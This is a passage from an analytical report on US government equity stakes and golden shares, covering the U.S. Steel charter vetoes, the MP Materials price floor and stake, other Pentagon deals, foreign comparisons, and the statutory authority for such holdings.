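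Article VI requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" whenever Trump is serving as President. At any other time it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the national security agreement. The White House told reporters that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", according to Spotlight PA (2025). The charter's wording does not support that answer, since it gives a later President no role. Newsio (2025) reported that David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

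Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the President's direct role was unique, but that one could argue it makes little difference because the agencies answer to the President anyway. He is probably right about a determined President. The direct role would matter more in routine cases, where department staff would normally handle a request and keep records that a successor could follow. If the charter requires both departments to agree, either could also block a request.

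Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the departments will hold the plant veto for almost two-thirds of its ten years, under Presidents who may care less about steel.

The charter bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm, from serving as Trump's designee. Ancora campaigned in early 2025 to replace U.S. Steel's management. The charter names two Ancora executives among those disqualified, along with Alan Kestenbaum, the firm's candidate for chief executive of U.S. Steel.

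If U.S. Steel acts without consent, the act is "null and void ab initio", meaning it never had legal effect. If the company sold a mill without consent, the buyer would not own the mill, and Nippon could not repair the sale by approving it afterwards. A careful buyer would not pay before seeing the written consent, so the rule needs little enforcement for sales and acquisitions.

Declaring an action void works less well in other cases. It does not restart a furnace that has been shut down, and if the six-month average price is too low, it is hard to say which sale is void. In these cases the government would have to ask a court for an order or threaten to reopen the whole purchase.

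### Granite City

The first test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Lutnick learned of the plan and called the chief executive, Dave Burritt. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick told Burritt he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share. U.S. Steel reversed the decision within days. It said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility" and that it had found a way to keep the plant processing steel slabs.

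*Tools of Statecraft* treats this as an exercise of the veto and noted in April 2026 that U.S. Steel was still complying. A formal veto may not have been needed, because silence counts as a refusal. Lutnick only had to make clear that consent would not come. When Lutnick called, Trump had not publicly named a designee.

It is also unclear whether the plan needed consent. The charter forbids the company to "close, idle or sell" Granite City before June 2027, except for temporary idling. By keeping the workers on the payroll, U.S. Steel may have hoped to argue that it was not closing the plant. Lutnick called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense". U.S. Steel gave way before any court could interpret the clause, as one would expect of a company whose owner had just spent eighteen months seeking the government's approval.

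The workers would have been paid either way, at least for a time, so the intervention preserved the plant's output and improved its chances of survival. In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace there, citing customer demand. The shutdown may have been a mistake even on commercial grounds, or the company may have been making the best of a plant it could not close. The Granite City veto expires on June 18, 2027, and under the June 2025 charter U.S. Steel could then close the plant without government consent.

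### The designee, the director and a newer charter

Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated November 20, named William Kimmitt as his designee and David Shapiro as the Class G director. Kimmitt is the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, whose agency also investigates steelmakers' complaints about cheap imports. Shapiro is chief counsel of the Investment Accelerator, a Commerce Department office that helps large investors. Both men keep these roles for as long as they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

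The companies had announced an "independent" director. Shapiro is independent of Nippon but not of the government. One director cannot outvote the rest of the board, so his main value to the government is probably information. Directors normally see plans for closures and investments well before the public does, so with Shapiro on the board, Commerce is less likely to be surprised by another decision like the one at Granite City.

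The letter also shows that U.S. Steel had replaced its charter. It cites the sixth version, while The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reported that the one filed in June was the fifth. Trump places the designee's powers in Article IV(B), Section 7, and the right to elect a director in Section 4 of the same article. Companies usually set out the terms of their stock in Article IV, so U.S. Steel most likely moved the vetoes out of Article VI and made them rights of the Class G share itself.

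If so, the vetoes would be harder to remove, because Delaware law protects the special rights of a class of shares. It would also explain why Trump writes that he holds the share and that his oversight of the company comes from it. But he does not quote the clauses, so his letter is not evidence that the list stayed the same. The table above gives the terms as of June 2025. The government must have been involved in the change, since the fifth charter allowed an amendment only with its consent or under the terms of the national security agreement.

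Granite City remains the only publicly reported case in which the government used its vetoes to block a company plan. The vetoes may also have influenced other decisions, since managers who expect a refusal can drop a plan before anyone outside the company hears of it.

### Golden shares in Britain, the European Union and China

The golden share is a British invention. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies to private investors and kept special shares in some of them, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. The share in the airport operator BAA, for example, stopped any investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes and let the government block the sale of certain airports. Some of the shares were temporary. The one in the carmaker Jaguar was due to expire at the end of 1990, but ministers gave it up a year early so that Ford could buy the company.

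From 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against several of these arrangements because they restricted the free movement of capital between countries without sufficient justification. Britain had to give up its BAA share after losing in 2003. The court did accept Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. Belgian ministers could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, had to act within a short deadline, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

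The Belgian case is a useful standard, although European law does not apply to U.S. Steel. Like the Belgian rules, Article VI lists specific decisions. But it sets no deadline for the President's answer, does not limit his grounds for refusal, and does not require him to give reasons. A President could refuse consent for reasons unrelated to steel or security, and the charter would give the company no basis for objecting.

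Britain still has golden shares in defense companies, including BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, and it recently took one in Royal Mail when the Czech company EP Group bought the postal service, according to Fortune (2025). Royal Mail is the closest parallel to U.S. Steel because the British government no longer owned the company and used a foreign takeover to obtain new rights. But those rights mainly concern Royal Mail's ownership, headquarters and tax residence, and they don't cover stamp prices.

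China's version is the "special management share", which state bodies began to take in technology companies in the 2010s. Typically a state-backed fund buys about 1 percent of an important subsidiary and gets a board seat and a say over certain decisions, often about online content. By 2023 the government had such shares in businesses owned by Alibaba and Tencent, according to ECGI (2026), a network of corporate governance researchers. The New York Sun's *The Problem With Trump’s ‘Golden Share’ in U.S. Steel* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal description of these shares as a "quieter form of control", because the companies can hardly refuse what officials ask. Lutnick's call to Burritt fits that description fairly well, though American companies can sue their government with a real chance of winning.

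The duration of the American veto is not very unusual compared with these examples, since the BAE and Rolls-Royce shares are decades old. The pricing clause is much more unusual, because golden shares usually protect a company's ownership, location or strategic assets, while Article VI also covers routine management matters such as prices, pay and purchasing. The most unusual feature is that the American terms name an individual. The British and Chinese shares belong to a government or a state body, so the power passes automatically to whoever runs it next.

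Article VI also has no clause that stops Nippon from selling its U.S. Steel stock, whereas Thatcher's golden shares existed mainly to control who could buy a company. The unpublished agreement may cover such a sale, and a foreign buyer would have to deal with CFIUS again.

### Enforcing promises or running a steel company

The best case for the golden share is that it makes Nippon keep the promises it made to win approval. Nippon said it would invest, stay in Pittsburgh and keep the plants open. Companies often make such promises during a takeover and later find reasons to abandon them. U.S. Steel tried to stop production at Granite City less than three months after the sale closed, and the government prevented it with one phone call, when a lawsuit might have taken years.

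Supporters add that the terms are less radical than they look, because many resemble ordinary CFIUS conditions. Plotinsky called the U.S. Steel deal unique, "although probably not as much so as people think". But he knew of no earlier case in which CFIUS had required a company to make capital investments.

*Tools of Statecraft* also argues that a golden share obliges the company to be loyal to the government as a stockholder. This is doubtful, because Delaware courts generally treat the special rights of preferred stock as a matter of contract. U.S. Steel's directors must respect the vetoes, but they don't have to manage the company in the government's interest. The paper's other argument is that a veto is more flexible than a fixed prohibition, since the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular change. That is an advantage in an industry where demand can collapse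 within months, but an ordinary contract offers some of the same flexibility, because the government can choose not to enforce a term.

Critics fear this flexibility. Suppose U.S. Steel asked to delay a project in Pennsylvania because orders had fallen. An official could agree on condition that the company kept an unprofitable mill open in a state with a close election. Nothing in Article VI rules out such a bargain, and the public might never learn of it. The enforcement argument does not resolve this objection, because the power to enforce the company's promises includes the power to waive them in exchange for something else.

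The limit on discounts and the duty to follow official advice on trade cases also go beyond holding Nippon to its investments, and give the government a continuing part in how U.S. Steel competes. Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at the Cato Institute, argues in The Dispatch that the arrangement amounts to nationalization. He notes that when American companies complain about subsidized imports, the US government itself has counted a foreign state's golden share as evidence that the state controls the exporter. "Nationalization" is too strong a word, since Nippon keeps the profits and chooses the managers, but Lincicome's evidence is about government control rather than ownership. He also doubts the security rationale, because the military needs very little American steel and buys none of it from U.S. Steel.

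Sources also disagree about whether Nippon accepted these terms freely. *Tools of Statecraft* stresses that a buyer can always abandon its deal. The Cato Institute (2026) contrasts the recent deals with older industrial policy, in which a company could refuse to join a program or leave it later. Nippon could have refused the terms in June 2025, but the alternative was a ban on the purchase. Since the sale closed, it has been unable to leave the arrangement without selling U.S. Steel.

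Wage negotiations in 2026 offered some evidence of how the vetoes affect bargaining when nobody invokes them. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article, quotes labor experts who thought the share would help the union, because U.S. Steel had already accepted limits on plant closures that unions normally have to bargain for. The share could also put pressure on Cleveland-Cliffs, which was negotiating with the same union and would not want a strike while its competitor kept working. Other experts expected the share to make U.S. Steel more cautious about pay, since a company that cannot easily close plants or postpone investments has fewer ways to save money in a downturn. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" under a President who does not define himself by support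 for unions.

The United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel reached a tentative contract in November, covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites. It includes $4.5 billion of investment at plants where the union represents the workers, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The golden share may have made that investment easier to win, but the union still had to bargain for it, because the charter protects Nippon's investment promises without reserving any of the money for union plants.

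## Stakes joined to purchases, loans and price guarantees: the defense deals

MP Materials, which runs the only rare earth mine in the United States, depends on the government more than Intel or U.S. Steel does. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, agreed to take a stake in MP, lend it money, guarantee the price of its main product for ten years and ensure that everything a planned factory produces is sold.

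In this bundled deal, the government is a shareholder, customer, lender and insurer. Its influence comes mainly from the contracts, because few managers would ignore a customer that may provide half of their revenue, whereas other shareholders can always outvote one with a tenth of the votes.

### The MP Materials package

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, which fighter jets, drones and electric cars use. Producers usually sell the two together, as NdPr. The main terms of the MP Materials deal appear in the company's press release (MP Materials, 2025) and its July 2025 securities filing, which Mason, Sainz and colleagues discuss in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*.

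| Government's role | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shareholder | $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into common stock at $30.03 a share, and a ten-year warrant at the same price |
| Insurer | A price floor of $110 a kilogram for NdPr, for ten years |
| Customer | A commitment that all magnets from a new factory will find buyers, for ten years after it is built |
| Lender | $150 million for 12 years, at one percentage point above the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds |

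The 15 percent usually given as the size of the department's stake in MP includes both the preferred stock and the warrant. Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) incorrectly attributes the whole 15 percent to the preferred stock and treats the warrant as an extra. A securities filing of August 2025 registers 24.5 million shares that the department could receive and resell. The preferred stock converts into 13.3 million of them ($400 million ÷ $30.03). The other 11.2 million come from the warrant, and the department would have to pay another $336 million to get them.

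The 15 percent is also a share of the stock that existed before the deal. If the new shares are included in the total, the department would own about 13 percent of MP after converting its preferred stock and exercising its warrant, or about 7.5 percent after converting the preferred stock alone. The department got no discount, unlike Commerce at Intel, because MP's shares were trading at about $30 before the announcement.

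According to the Federation of American Scientists, MP had to raise another $350 million from the department, other investors or a larger bank loan. Within weeks it sold $650 million of new shares to the public, so it probably did not need any of the $350 million from the department.

The loan pays for equipment to separate heavy rare earths, which magnets need in order to work at high temperatures. MP has to build that equipment only if it gets the loan.

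According to MP, the department must ensure that "defense and commercial customers" buy all the magnets the factory makes, about 7,000 tonnes a year. The commitment is often described as a promise to buy the whole output, but the department only has to buy what other customers, such as carmakers, don't. MP expects to start bringing the factory into operation in 2028.

MP Materials and the Department of Defense also share profits. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) gives the formula, which is based on EBITDA, a rough measure of cash profit before interest, taxes and the wearing out of equipment. MP keeps the first $140 million a year, the department receives the next $30 million, and the two split anything above $170 million equally. On $200 million, the department would receive $30 million plus half of the last $30 million, or $45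 million in total. The middle band is an odd design, because MP gains nothing by raising its profit from $140 million to $170 million.

### What the price floor costs

A price floor is a promise to make up the difference if a product sells below a set price. The department set MP's floor for NdPr at $110 a kilogram. MP received an average of $51 a kilogram in 2024, and at that price the department would owe it $59 a kilogram, or 54 percent of what MP would earn from the product. If the market price rises above $110, MP pays the department 30 percent of the excess.

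The last column below assumes 6,500 tonnes of NdPr a year, roughly what MP could make after a planned expansion of its mine.

| Market price per kg | Department pays or receives per kg | MP ends up with per kg | Department's yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | pays $59 | $110 | pays $384 million |
| $80 | pays $30 | $110 | pays $195 million |
| $110 | nothing | $110 | nothing |
| $150 | receives $12 | $138 | receives $78 million |

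At the 2024 price, one year of support at full output would cost nearly as much as the preferred stock did. To earn back the cost of one year at $51, the department would need a year of equal output at about $307. When the price rises above the floor, MP gets most of the benefit, and the department gains mainly by no longer having to make payments.

The department's shares recover only a little of the subsidy it pays MP. The payments raise MP's profits, but even with a 13 percent holding, the department's share of each extra dollar of profit would be only about 13 cents.

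The price floor covers NdPr that MP sells, stockpiles or turns into its own magnets, so MP can collect the payment before it has found a buyer. The floor could also weaken MP's reason to bargain, because if the payment depends on the actual selling price, MP ends up with $110 whether it sells at $60 or at $80. The contract therefore requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the best price, as Kannan and colleagues note, but the parties could easily dispute what that phrase requires.

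The department has to find this money every year. At least part of it will probably come from a fund under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which can carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next. That amount would cover just under two years of payments at full output and the 2024 price.

### What MP agreed to in return

MP accepted restrictions that resemble parts of the U.S. Steel charter. It may not nominate a foreign citizen to its board without the department's consent, and it must oppose any shareholder nominee who is not a US citizen. It also needs consent for certain share and asset deals. It had to end its share buyback program and stop selling to certain foreign customers.

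The last condition mattered most to the business. Until 2022, MP earned more than 95 percent of its revenue from concentrate, a partly processed ore, and sold most of it to an affiliate of Shenghe Resources, a Chinese rare earth company that is one of MP's largest shareholders. The Pentagon agreement rules out any future shipments. MP had no concentrate revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and lost $41.8 million, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025).

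The price floor took effect on October 1. A year later, MP reported an unexpected adjusted profit on higher sales volumes (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*).

The department got MP to rule out business with its oldest big customer by offering to replace the revenue. As a 13 percent shareholder, it could hardly have forced the company to agree, especially since the customer also owned a large block of MP's stock.

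### A rocket-motor business and a second magnet maker

The government was the main source of demand for L3Harris, a large defense contractor, long before it became an investor. The company's Missile Solutions business makes solid rocket motors for American and allied missiles. L3Harris (2026) announced in January 2026 that the department would invest $1 billion in that business, and the proposed investment closed on April 23.

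The department holds convertible preferred stock in the missile business rather than in L3Harris itself. The stock converts automatically to common stock when the business goes public, and the department also gets warrants to buy more. L3Harris will keep roughly 80 percent of the business, according to Washington Technology's *DOD completes $1B investment in L3Harris missile solutions unit* (2026). By June the business had a new name, Axyv, and L3Harris had hired JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to arrange the listing, according to BFM Bourse's *L3Harris prépare l'introduction en Bourse de sa division de missiles Axyv*. L3Harris planned the listing for the second half of 2026.

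As a part owner, the department gains when the business charges more, but as a customer it loses much more. If it overpaid for motors by $100 million, at most about $20 million of the extra profit would belong to it, because L3Harris owns about 80 percent of the business. The department therefore still has a strong financial reason to bargain hard. Favoritism in awarding contracts is a more plausible danger than deliberate overpayment.

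The investment's success also depends on what the department later buys. L3Harris is spending the $1 billion partly on larger, more modern factories, which will pay off only if orders follow. The department mostly controls those orders, either directly or through the missile makers that install the motors.

In November 2025 the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies with technologies important to national security, announced a $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements, a young magnet maker in North Carolina. The Commerce Department announced $50 million under the CHIPS Act in exchange for the same amount of equity. Both federal commitments were preliminary when announced. Private investors were to add about $550 million. Vulcan aims to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year.

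The Defense Department is also due to get warrants in Vulcan. The Council on Foreign Relations lists these warrants alongside those in several other minerals deals. Datta explains in *Evaluating a new tool* that a lender can lose everything it lent but can gain only the interest, whereas a warrant also gives it part of the profit if a risky borrower succeeds. Congress insisted on warrants for this reason when it rescued Chrysler.

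The Vulcan announcement included no price floor like MP's, so the Pentagon's influence over the company would come mainly from the loan. A lender can usually withhold the next installment if the borrower misses a condition. Commerce gave up a similar power at Intel.

### The Economic Defense Unit

The Pentagon made its first deals before it had a dedicated office for them. The Senate Armed Services Committee called for one in July 2025. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assigned a new Economic Defense Unit to help write a playbook for grants, loans, purchase commitments and investments, according to Defence24. The department set up the unit in early 2026. Its director is George Kollitides, and its nickname is "Deal Team Six" (Axios, *Pentagon's "Deal Team Six" has big-money ambitions*, 2026).

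Recruiters offered Wall Street bankers the chance to help invest $200 billion over three years. The unit has far less than that to spend on shares. The figure matches the amount of loans and loan guarantees that a July 2025 budget law allows the Office of Strategic Capital to support. The unit works alongside that office, whose power under its founding statute is to provide credit, as the Cato Institute points out. The Pentagon requested $593 million in research and development funds for the unit itself for fiscal year 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

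The money for MP's preferred stock came largely from the July 2025 law and the Defense Production Act. Whether those sources allow the Defense Department to buy shares is disputed.

The Office of Strategic Capital's pilot lending program has the clearest published criteria for choosing deals. It considered how far an investment served US security or economic interests, whether federal money would let the investment go ahead sooner, and whether the borrower was creditworthy. The office's lending rules also barred loans for technology that only the government would use and loans whose repayment would depend mostly on federal money.

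The repayment rule is hard to reconcile with a bundled deal. At the 2024 price, more than half of MP's income from NdPr would be federal money, and MP also has a loan from this office. MP's loan came under the 2025 law, so the earlier rule may not have applied. But the rule was sensible, because a lender that also guarantees the borrower's revenue can end up repaying itself.

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, told senators that the aim of the stakes was "performance outcomes" for companies. "Our goal is not economic returns," he said, according to Defense One (2026). If so, the Pentagon should judge a deal by the magnets or motors it produces, and a large gain on the shares would not show that the deal had succeeded.

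Kollitides shared a LinkedIn post by a mining executive which said that companies with federal equity or debt guarantees "will have easier access to offtake agreements" (long-term purchase contracts), as well as help with permits. The Cato Institute reads this as a warning to companies that stay independent. Sharing a post is weak evidence of policy, though the post describes MP's position fairly accurately.

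The Pentagon's known stakes are in minerals, magnets and rocket motors rather than software. According to unconfirmed reports in 2026, it was negotiating packages of loans and equity with a few American drone makers. The Office of Strategic Capital could lend to some companies of this kind, because its list of 33 technologies includes autonomous mobile robots, cybersecurity and edge computing (processing data close to where devices collect it). The list has no separate category for artificial intelligence.

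### If the government stopped buying

A later administration could cancel the price floor and the magnet commitment but keep its shares in MP. Congress could cause much the same result by refusing to provide the money. MP warned investors about both possibilities, and about the risk that a court or a later government might find the deal unauthorized.

The government's influence through the price floor is greatest when Chinese supply is cheap and almost disappears when rare earths are expensive. In mid-2025 it cost MP an estimated $50 to $60 to produce a kilogram of NdPr, and the company hoped to reach $40 at full capacity. At a market price of $51, losing the floor would leave MP with little or no profit, so the threat of cancellation would be powerful. At $150, cancellation would free MP from paying the department $12 a kilogram, and its managers might welcome it.

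A threat to cancel also works only until the government carries it out. The department would then have at most 13 percent of the votes in a company probably worth less because of the cancellation. It could help decide a close vote but could not choose the board or order MP to build anything.

The government would still be a lender, with whatever protections the $150 million loan gives it. The consent rights are harder to predict. If they exist only in a contract, MP could argue that the government's breach released it from them. If they belong to the preferred stock, they would probably last as long as the department held it. The ban on sales to China would matter most, because a company that had lost its guaranteed price would have good reason to return to its old customers there. If the ban lapsed, the government would have to rely on regulatory powers such as export controls.

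The magnet factory would be in the weakest position. MP told investors it could struggle to find other customers for "highly-specialized products" if the partnership ended. General Motors and Apple have agreed to buy magnets from MP, but mainly from its existing plant in Texas.

Rocket motors have even fewer alternative buyers, since sales to allies need US approval too. The Pentagon could sell its shares in L3Harris's motor business and lose almost no influence, as long as it kept buying missiles that use the motors. If it stopped buying them, the shares would give it a vote in a business with idle factories. In November 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told contractors that those who resisted the Pentagon's changes "will be gone". His warning was credible even though the department owned no stock in most of the companies he was addressing.

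### Could purchase contracts have done it alone?

The case for the MP deal starts with China's dominance of rare earths. China mines more than 60 percent of the world's supply, processes more than 80 percent and makes around 90 percent of high-performance magnets. It restricted exports in April and October 2025. Its producers also have cheap capital and decades of experience, so they can sell at prices that ruin competitors. MP's mine stopped operating after a fall in rare earth prices helped bankrupt its previous owner, Molycorp, in 2015.

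Grants don't protect mines from low prices. The Pentagon gave one to Jervois, which was developing a cobalt mine in Idaho, but the company still suspended work there when prices were low. A grant helps build a mine, whereas a price floor also keeps it running when a foreign competitor cuts prices. This is the strongest argument for the MP deal, but it supports the price floor rather than the shares.

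Supporters make a separate case for equity. CSIS argues that American companies driven by profit are unlikely to compete with foreign ones whose governments absorb their losses, and that federal investment encourages private investment. Equity also suits a company facing years of construction because it requires no fixed payments. Cadenazzi told the senators that equity proved the department's commitment. But the government can sell its shares, while a ten-year price guarantee commits it to more money for a set time.

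Datta objects that a company with a guaranteed price, a guaranteed buyer and a cheap loan could potentially raise the rest privately. The private money committed to MP supports his view. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion for the magnet factory as part of the announcement. Apple signed a $500 million agreement within days, and investors bought $650 million of new stock. All of them knew the government was a shareholder, so one cannot separate the effect of the stake from that of the contracts. But the contracts are what made MP's revenue predictable, and investors were paying for future revenue.

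Datta also gives the best reply, which is that if the government covers the losses and owns nothing, private shareholders collect the gains from a public guarantee. MP's shares doubled to $63 within two weeks of the deal. At that price, the department had a paper gain of about $810 million on its preferred stock and warrant, which would otherwise have gone to other investors.

By November 16, 2026, MP's shares had fallen to $36.09, according to Earnings Feed's *MP* (2026), and the department's gain had shrunk to about $150 million. Five months of price support would cost more than that if MP produced at full output and prices were at their 2024 level. The government can also share in gains by contract, without owning stock, as the CHIPS Act office did in its earlier grants and as MP's own contracts do through the 30 percent clause and the profit split. The equity therefore adds a chance of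 profit for taxpayers, but the purchase contracts are the main means of securing supply.

They have a drawback of their own, however, because they cover a single company. A competitor without a floor must sell at the market price, while MP can count on $110. Datta and Harrell warned that the deal in effect gave MP a monopoly in magnets and could crowd out companies such as Niron Magnetics, a Minnesota startup developing magnets that need no rare earths. Federal support for Vulcan weakens the monopoly charge, but Vulcan's loan does not protect it from low prices as MP's floor does. Offering the same floor to every American producer, or having them bid for support, would be fairer to newcomers. It could also cost much more, and in 2025 no other American rare earth mine was operating to bid against MP.

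MP's mine can't supply enough of the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, that magnets usually need to work at high temperatures, and neither the shares nor the contracts can change that. Kannan and colleagues estimate that making 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets a year could take 50 to 1,000 tonnes of these metals, and that MP could recover less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year from its own ore even after expanding. Almost all of the mines that supply dysprosium and terbium are in China and Myanmar. MP plans to make up the shortfall by recycling old magnets and processing ore from other companies.

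## Whether the government may lawfully own the shares

The Commerce and Defense departments made most of the deals since 2025, but no statute expressly lets either buy shares in companies like Intel or MP Materials. Both rely on broad statutory wording about agreements, assistance and purchases. Harrell, a lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, asks first whether a statute permits the agency to take equity as part of the deal and, if so, whether any general law forbids it.

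| Law | Operative words | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| Section 721 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) | CFIUS may "enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" | The golden share in U.S. Steel |
| CHIPS Act, with Commerce's contracting powers | "Federal financial assistance"; "other transactions" | Intel |
| Title III of the DPA | "purchases of or commitments to purchase an industrial resource"; "the development of production capabilities" | Probably MP Materials |
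| Industrial Base Fund, with money from the July 2025 budget law | "investments in critical minerals supply chains" | Probably other Pentagon stakes |
| The 2018 law that created the DFC | "equity or quasi-equity securities" | The DFC's own stakes |

Only the last of these mentions equity.

### A condition on a foreign purchase

Of the four laws that don't mention equity, section 721 gives the government the strongest legal basis for holding shares. CFIUS can attach almost any condition to a foreign purchase, and it was vetting directors long before it asked for a golden share. Under Harrell's reading of the statute, the government can ask for such a share but can't compel a company to issue one, because the buyer can always drop the purchase. The government paid nothing for the golden share, so it did not need an appropriation.

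The condition must still address a security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". A veto over closing steelworks meets that test if the country needs the capacity and a foreign owner is more likely to cut it. The limit on discounts is harder to defend, because it applies whatever the reason for the low price.

Courts will probably never decide this question. The statute bars them from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that companies still have a right to a fair procedure, but Nippon has little reason to reopen its case now that its purchase has gone through.

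### The CHIPS Act and the Intel shares

The CHIPS Act tells Commerce to provide financial assistance that will "incentivize investment in facilities and equipment" for making chips in the United States. Congress had grants and loans in mind and set limits on the size of each. The act neither authorizes nor rules out equity. To justify the Intel shares under the act, Commerce has to treat a share purchase as another form of assistance. It can also cite its power to enter "other transactions", which are agreements outside the ordinary rules for contracts and grants. Commerce can set whatever terms it considers appropriate for these agreements. Harrell calls this reading of the act expansive but not implausible.

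Harrell is more troubled that Commerce paid Intel early and released it from its factory milestones, so that money Congress had provided for building factories went to buying shares instead. He concludes that the deal appears to violate the spirit of the CHIPS Act but probably complies with its letter, because Intel had already done a good deal of construction.

The two sides also disagree about what a failed amendment implies. In 2022, while the Senate was debating CHIPS Act funding, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring Commerce to obtain warrants or equity from the companies it funded, but the Senate never adopted the proposal. Opponents of the Intel deal infer that Congress considered equity and chose grants and loans, which is roughly how the Biden administration understood the act. Supporters reply that the amendment would have made equity compulsory, and that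 senators who opposed a requirement may have been willing to leave equity optional.

The supporters' inference is more careful, and courts give failed amendments little weight anyway. But the inference only removes an objection, and Commerce still has to show that the statute's text gives it the power to buy shares.

An opinion from the administration's own lawyers makes it harder to argue that the government may lawfully own the shares. Natcast was a nonprofit corporation, set up under President Biden to run a national chip research center with up to $7.4 billion of CHIPS Act money. On August 20, 2025, two days before Commerce signed the Intel agreement, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told Commerce that the creation of Natcast had been illegal. Lutnick (2025) repeated that conclusion in a letter to Natcast's chief executive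 on August 25. The office's written opinion, *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), followed in September and describes the CHIPS Act's "other transactions" clause as "the antithesis of a specific authorization".

The opinion does not mention Intel, and it addresses a narrower question. The law at issue requires specific authorization to create a corporation, and buying a minority stake may not be subject to an equally strict rule. But the Office of Legal Counsel also cited the Supreme Court decisions against Biden's cancellation of student debt and the pandemic eviction ban. In those cases the Court refused to read broadly worded statutes as granting sweeping power, and a shareholder can cite both decisions against the Intel deal.

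Those cases fall under the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants an agency to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. An $8.9 billion purchase is small compared with the hundreds of billions at stake in student debt, so opponents would do better to argue that a general power to buy into private companies is significant, whatever the size of the first purchase.

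### The Pentagon's legal bases

Title III of the DPA lets the President support the production of goods needed for national defense. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, explains how the Pentagon might use it to justify buying shares. The act defines an "industrial resource" to include services, which in turn include any effort "needed for or incidental to" production. A company's sale of shares to raise capital could then count as a service that the government buys. This reading is strained because an investor normally supplies capital rather than buying a service. Title III's language on developing production capabilities supports a simpler argument.

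Press rejects both readings, partly on historical grounds. The clause first appeared under the heading "Purchases of raw materials", which suggests that Congress meant supply contracts. Title II of the original act let the government requisition property, until Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Press argues that Title II would have been largely unnecessary if Title III already let the government acquire interests in companies. That argument is weaker than the first, because requisition, unlike a share purchase, doesn't require the owner's agreement.

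His procedural objection is more damaging, because it does not depend on what the clause means. Before using this part of Title III, the President must personally determine that:

- a shortfall in domestic industry threatens national defense;
- industry cannot be expected to fix it in time without government help;
- the chosen method is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical one.

The President must also notify Congress in writing, and Congress must authorize in advance any spending above $50 million. The Pentagon paid eight times that much for its preferred stock in MP Materials. The President can waive these requirements to avert a shortfall, but Press found no disclosed waiver and no notice to Congress. Title III does allow purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Harrell thinks this could override restrictions in other statutes, but it would be odd if it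 also canceled Title III's own conditions.

MP's sales guarantees are closer to the wording of Title III than the government's shares in the company are, because the act mentions commitments to purchase. A court that accepted Press's reading could therefore cancel the stake and leave the guarantees in place, unless it found that the missing procedure affected both.

The Pentagon has also pointed to its Industrial Base Fund, which supports defense suppliers. The July 2025 budget law gave the fund more than $8 billion, including $5 billion for "investments" in critical minerals. Buying shares is investing in the ordinary sense, so the Pentagon has a textual argument that Commerce lacks. But in December 2025, Congress amended the fund's governing statute in the defense act for fiscal 2026 and listed the forms that payments could take, which did not include equity. This weakens the legal case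 for the stake in L3Harris's missile business, which closed in April 2026, if the money came from this fund. It matters less for the MP Materials deal, which was made in July 2025, before the amendment.

The White House budget office had asked Congress to include an express equity power for the Pentagon in the same act, but Congress left it out. Press takes the request as evidence that the administration knew it lacked the power. Agencies sometimes ask for a clear statement of powers they think they already have, so the request is not conclusive, but it weakens any confident claim that the Pentagon already had the power.

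The Pentagon has a legal opinion. Mueller (2026) reported in *‘This pushes the boundaries’* that the White House helped the Pentagon explain the legality of stakes in more than half a dozen companies. Such an opinion can reassure the officials who sign the deals, but it does not bind a court.

### The one express power

The DFC's position is much simpler because its 2018 statute lets it purchase, invest in "or otherwise acquire" equity, as long as it is a minority investor. The defense act for fiscal 2026 raised the ceiling on the DFC's total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. That ceiling covers loans, guarantees and insurance as well as equity.

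Congress created the DFC mainly to support development abroad, so it is an unlikely buyer of a stake in an Ohio chip factory. Harrell suggests that the words "otherwise acquire" might let the DFC accept shares that a company hands over as part of a deal with another agency. No court has ruled on that reading, which would have a development bank holding shares for the rest of the government.

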